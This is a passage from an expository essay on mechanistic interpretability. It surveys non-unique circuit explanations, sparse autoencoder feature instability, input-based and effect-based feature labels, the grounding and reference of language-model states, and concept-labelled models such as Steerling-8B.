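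Researchers could instead measure how complex a map has to be to succeed, and prefer algorithms that need only simple maps. They had already tried this with probes, which can memorise the answers if they are complex enough, but never agreed on how much complexity to allow. Preferring simple maps also faces the same objection as Evans's preference for simple translations, that simplicity may have nothing to do with correctness.

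Another limit is to require that the map work on new inputs. In the experiment with names, the maps succeeded on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. This limit seems better motivated than a preference for simplicity, because a map that works like a lookup table would not be expected to succeed on cases missing from the table. But it depends on which new inputs researchers choose, since a test with only familiar names would not have exposed the failure.

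### Whether one explanation is necessary

Méloux and colleagues suggest three responses to their results. Researchers could adopt stricter criteria, accept that several explanations are sometimes equally valid, as in some other sciences, or decide that they don't need a unique explanation. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that allows this may be good enough, but they think non-uniqueness is a problem if the aim is to understand it.

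Control and understanding are less separate than this suggests. Suppose someone wants to stop the hand-built network from computing XOR. According to the "either but not both" explanation, turning off the "either" unit should be enough, but the network still computes XOR. Explanations that give the same output for every input can differ on what happens when the network is changed, so anyone who wants to control the network needs to know which is right. If two explanations also match on the effects of every possible change, choosing between them makes no difference to control.

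A test in *Poking and Editing the Circuits* shows how hard it can be to settle such disagreements. Two circuits in a small XOR network predicted its outputs equally well, even with noisy and unusual inputs. When the researchers changed units inside the circuits, one circuit tracked the full network slightly better. They then set units outside the circuits to extreme values, and every circuit they tested failed to predict the result. Units that an explanation leaves out can therefore still affect the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

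Explanations may also fail in new settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) lists this among the field's problems and relates it to the argument that such failures come from non-identifiability. If several explanations fit the original tests, researchers have no reason to expect the one they picked to fit elsewhere.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers report the whole class of explanations that their evidence can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, researchers may conclude that the layer affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal.

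Joshi and colleagues also compare interpretability to Quine's and Davidson's problem of understanding an unknown language. A researcher can do more than Quine's linguist, who could only ask questions and watch, but this advantage applies only to what happens inside the network. Sutter and colleagues fix in advance how the algorithm's inputs and outputs correspond to the network's. Without that step, the old rival interpretations are possible again. For example, if we read true as false and false as true throughout the hand-built network, it computes whether its two inputs are the same instead of XOR.

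### When two explanations count as one

Some rival explanations may differ only in wording. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. By this standard, the four labellings of the circuit with "either" and "both" are equivalent if we allow relabelling, because any network that fits one fits them all. They differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. But "either but not both" and "first only or second only" are not equivalent, because a network with only the "either" and "both" units can carry out the former but not the latter.

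Sun and Toneva also developed a test of whether two networks share an explanation, which works even if nobody knows the explanation. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation converts one set of activations into the other. If the networks share an explanation, neither the variants nor the other network should be consistently closer. The test gives a score between 0 and 1, called congruity.

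Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to tell whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01.

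They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agreed with earlier research that found the two families use different circuits for the task.

The test has two limitations. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models using circuits that other researchers had found, and a different circuit would have left different parts to alter. Their definition of equivalence also depends on which maps researchers allow. They note that if every map is allowed, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the definition no longer separates one explanation from another. The definition can merge explanations that differ only in their labels, but researchers have to limit which maps they allow before they use it.

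### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Two circuits that look different may also be samples of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, the next word should be D. The researchers divided words into four bands by how common they were in the models' training data, and added a mixed set as a control. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each model in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

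The search removes connections that have little effect on the output. In the largest model, two circuits found with the same band of words shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and a researcher might have concluded from it that the model handles rare and common words differently.

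Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by starting with the connections that all five conditions shared, then adding those that the search had selected for only one condition. If the added connections did something special for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. But in the largest model, they helped the other conditions 97% as much as their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between runs with rare and common words also suggested that the model represents both interchangeably.

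The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. It did not generally recur in a second task, matching verbs to their subjects.

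They also checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Switching off components confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

Two circuits can succeed on all the same inputs without sharing a mechanism. The two smallest circuits in the hand-built network both give the right output for every input, but they use different algorithms and share no hidden units. The copying circuits share a core of connections that produces almost all of the copying, which is better evidence that they are versions of one mechanism. This finding concerns connections between whole components of the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether rare and common words use different features inside a component.

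## Naming the features inside large language models

To tell whether two mechanisms use the same features, researchers first need a way to find features. They can't simply treat each neuron as a feature, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a language model represents more features than it has directions. A layer of 768 neurons has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Nearly right angles are enough if only a few features are active at once, because those features rarely interfere. Each direction then involves many neurons, so each neuron responds a little to many features.

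### A dictionary for activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of a long list of candidate features, called a dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a direction in the space of activations. An encoder first gives every entry an amount, which is zero for most of them. A decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its amount and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average, over many tokens:

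Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the amounts)

Here x is the list of real activations and x̂ is the rebuilt list, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest amounts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 Small with up to 98,304 entries, of which only 35 to 44 on average were active for a token.

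Two dictionaries that rebuild the activations equally well, with equally sparse amounts, have the same loss, because the loss doesn't depend on what the entries mean or how the model later uses its activations. Suppose a model stores eight wind directions in two neurons as points on a circle, with north at (0, 1), northeast at (0.71, 0.71), east at (1, 0), and so on. One dictionary has entries for north, east, south and west, and another has entries for the four directions in between.

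| Wind | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| north | 1 × north | 0.71 × northwest + 0.71 × northeast |
| northeast | 0.71 × north + 0.71 × east | 1 × northeast |
| east | 1 × east | 0.71 × northeast + 0.71 × southeast |

Both dictionaries rebuild all eight winds exactly. Each uses one entry for four of the winds and two entries for the other four, so the penalty is the same. Turning the circle by 45° moves each wind onto another and changes one dictionary into the other. This turn is an automorphism of the activations, like the swap of "left" and "right". A researcher with the first dictionary would report a feature for north winds, but a researcher with the second would report that there is none.

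### When only the random seed changes

Real activations are less symmetrical than this, so finding out how often dictionaries differ takes experiments. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on one layer of Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the random starting weights.

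They paired the entries one to one to maximise total similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Only 42% of the entries were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries, only 30% were. The threshold was not especially strict, since neighbouring entries in the two wind dictionaries, which are 45° apart, have a similarity of 0.71.

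Some of the unshared entries had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other dictionary was active on characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Anyone who trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no feature for those citations.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result with 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

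The unstable entries differ from run to run, but together they seem to cover much the same region of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could happen using synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature found in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. More training did not eliminate the unstable entries in GPT-2, where their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

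Part of the disagreement about stability comes from how researchers measure it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders and concludes that careful design can make features reproducible. But that figure is the average similarity between paired entries, so many pairs could still fall below 0.7. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists instability across seeds among the challenges and failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

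Even a stable dictionary may not determine which features are active. If a dictionary had entries for all eight winds, an encoder could describe a northeast wind as "northeast" or as "north" plus "east". Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this kind of ambiguity can remain when the dictionary is fixed. They also measured it in Pythia 160M, using autoencoders that kept 40 entries per token. Entries paired across autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.81, but the active entries overlapped by only 40%, so roughly 23 of each autoencoder's 40 active entries had their partner active in the other.

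Allowing negative amounts raised the overlap to 63% but made the reconstruction slightly worse. A more powerful encoder gave the best reconstruction but lowered the overlap to 38%, so better reconstruction does not guarantee greater overlap. On invented data, the same encoder had reached almost 100% overlap.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* when they varied the amount of training data. They compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type came close to the 500-million-token autoencoder's reconstruction, but only 2% of its entries closely matched entries in that autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the dictionaries converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that only one set of features is best, and that assumption fails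 for the winds.

### When the dictionary grows

The size of the dictionary is also a choice. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They copied entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked the reconstruction. It improved when the smaller dictionary had lacked the information in those entries, and got worse when that information was already there and was now counted twice. The 1,536-entry dictionary had 657 entries with no close counterpart in the 768-entry one, including one for the phrase "make sure".

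Other entries in larger dictionaries were finer versions of entries in smaller ones, an effect known as feature splitting. Leask and colleagues describe earlier work in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six entries rebuilds the activations for a blue square from "blue" and "square". With nine entries, it can have one for every combination and rebuild the same activations from "blue square" alone. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately, because fewer entries are active at a time.

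To see whether real entries were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so the Einstein entry may contain something that no sum of these parts captures.

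Williams and colleagues question whether there must be one true way to divide up a network. They suggest that researchers should choose the division that suits their purpose, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. This fits feature splitting well, because a network can have both a general base64 feature and three more specific ones. It also fits the two wind dictionaries, which convert into each other without loss, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do.

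But one dictionary might better describe how the rest of the network uses the activations. If a later layer reacts only when the wind is almost exactly north, one entry of the first dictionary describes what it responds to, while the second dictionary needs a combination of two. This difference doesn't affect an autoencoder's training, which uses only the activations. To find out which dictionary fits better, researchers would have to change the activations, as they do with interchange interventions in small networks.

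### Labels from causes and labels from effects

Dictionary entries come without names, so researchers usually name one by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. This method resembles a tracking theory and has a similar weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them. The fly and the speck likewise always occur together in the frog's pond.

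Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful label of this kind shows only that the description predicts when the feature will be active on new text. It does not show what the feature does. It also does not show that the model has learned anything, since Gerasimov and colleagues got high-scoring descriptions even for features of a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features reappeared with a new seed, so checking stability revealed a failure that could not be seen from the labels.

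A researcher can instead name a feature by its effect on what the model writes. This is closer to an inferential role, though it covers only the half that concerns what follows from a concept. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two kinds of label with two tests:

- For inputs, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
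- For outputs, the researchers turned up the feature while the model wrote, and did the same with two other features chosen at random. The label passed if a judge could use it to pick out the right set of texts, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

Labels from inputs did better on the first test and labels from effects did better on the second, the output test, often by a wide margin. For one group of features in Gemma-2, labels from inputs passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for labels from effects. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best.

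One feature was active on passages about competition in finance and business, and turning it up made the model write about war. A label based only on the passages or only on the model's writing would mislead, but together they suggest something like "war" as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

Sometimes the passages that activate a feature are harder to reconcile with its effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined features labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because they were most active on passages in which a model says that it is only an AI. When they turned these features up, a Qwen model shifted to a contemplative voice and a Gemma model began to write as "we". They also found three features that could each substitute for the others. Suppressing any one did little harm, but suppressing all three reduced the model's answers on unrelated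 tasks to placeholder text. A feature's effect can thus depend on which others are available, as holists expect of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) recommends measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts before giving it a single name.

The better kind of label may depend on the feature's layer. Liu and Deng used a model's weights to calculate which input words each feature responds to most directly and which output words it promotes. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features responded to a clear cluster of related words, but almost none promoted one. Features that responded to a clear cluster had nearly disappeared after the first third of the network, and by the last layer more than half of the features promoted one. The exact shares depend on Liu and Deng's cut-offs, but the pattern held when they varied them. Many features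 in the layers between had no clear cluster of input or output words. Some of these may direct the model's attention from one part of a text to another, and a label like "war" or "trust" could not describe that role.

### Whether the states refer to anything

Both kinds of label connect a feature with text. A feature that is active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and makes a model write about the bridge might represent the bridge itself or only a pattern in how people use its name. Williams and colleagues list this as an open question.

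Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended the inferentialist answer in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), arguing that meaning comes from conceptual role and that language models probably capture important aspects of it. A role consists of relations among internal states, so we can tell whether a model has meanings only by looking at how its states are related, not from its design, its training data or the goal of predicting text. On this view, a model that has never seen a cat could still have a concept of one, just as people can understand "phlogiston" although it refers to nothing.

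The swapping argument limits this defence. It applies to a model's states as much as to a person's, so the relations among those states do not make any of them about cats. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they defend meaning, not reference. But reference matters to a user who asks a model whether a mushroom is poisonous, because the user wants an answer about the mushroom.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that the central one is referential, a connection between a state and what it is about. They think this connection requires the right causal and historical relations to the world, much as in theories that appeal to biological function. They think some language models have these relations, especially those that developers have trained further on human ratings. Raters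 tend to prefer true answers, so the training selects states partly for how well they fit the world. In their view, a system does not need a camera or a body to have referential grounding, and having one is not enough, because a system could receive images without having states whose function is to represent what the images show.

This account at least links the model's states to something outside the text. However, raters can reward a convincing mistake, so training might equally select states for matching what raters believe rather than the truth. Because the two usually coincide, as food and specks do, a history of selection does not obviously favour one over the other.

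Learning only from text doesn't by itself rule out reference. Putnam's beliefs about electrons came mainly from textbooks, and his word "electron" still referred to electrons. But he had also handled wires and magnets, and he meant to use the word as physicists did. Anyone who claims that a language model's words refer has to explain what replaces this experience and intention, or why a model doesn't need them.

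### Fixing the concepts before training

Developers can choose the names first, instead of finding features in a finished model and then naming them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, trained a program to mark which concepts occur in each passage, and used it to label over a trillion tokens.

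Steerling-8B has a layer just before its output with a direction for each concept and an extra part for whatever the concepts miss. The score of every possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the extra part, so a researcher can see how much each concept contributed and increase or reduce that contribution. The model scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In a series of smaller models, those trained with more computing power also predicted the concepts more accurately.

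A fixed list removes the ambiguity in the wind example. If the list includes "north wind" and the labels are accurate, training with a new seed should give the same entry the same name. The labels anchor the entry's meaning, but they come from people's understanding of the texts, not from the model's own contact with winds. They also mainly constrain the input side. Training rewards an entry for being active on passages about war, but the model still learns on its own which words the entry should promote, so the entry's causes and effects could fail to match, as they did for the feature about business.

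The list reflects choices about which tags to merge, and a different 33,000 concepts might have worked equally well. The layers before the inserted one and the extra part have no preset concepts, so a researcher who wants to interpret them has to choose a dictionary.
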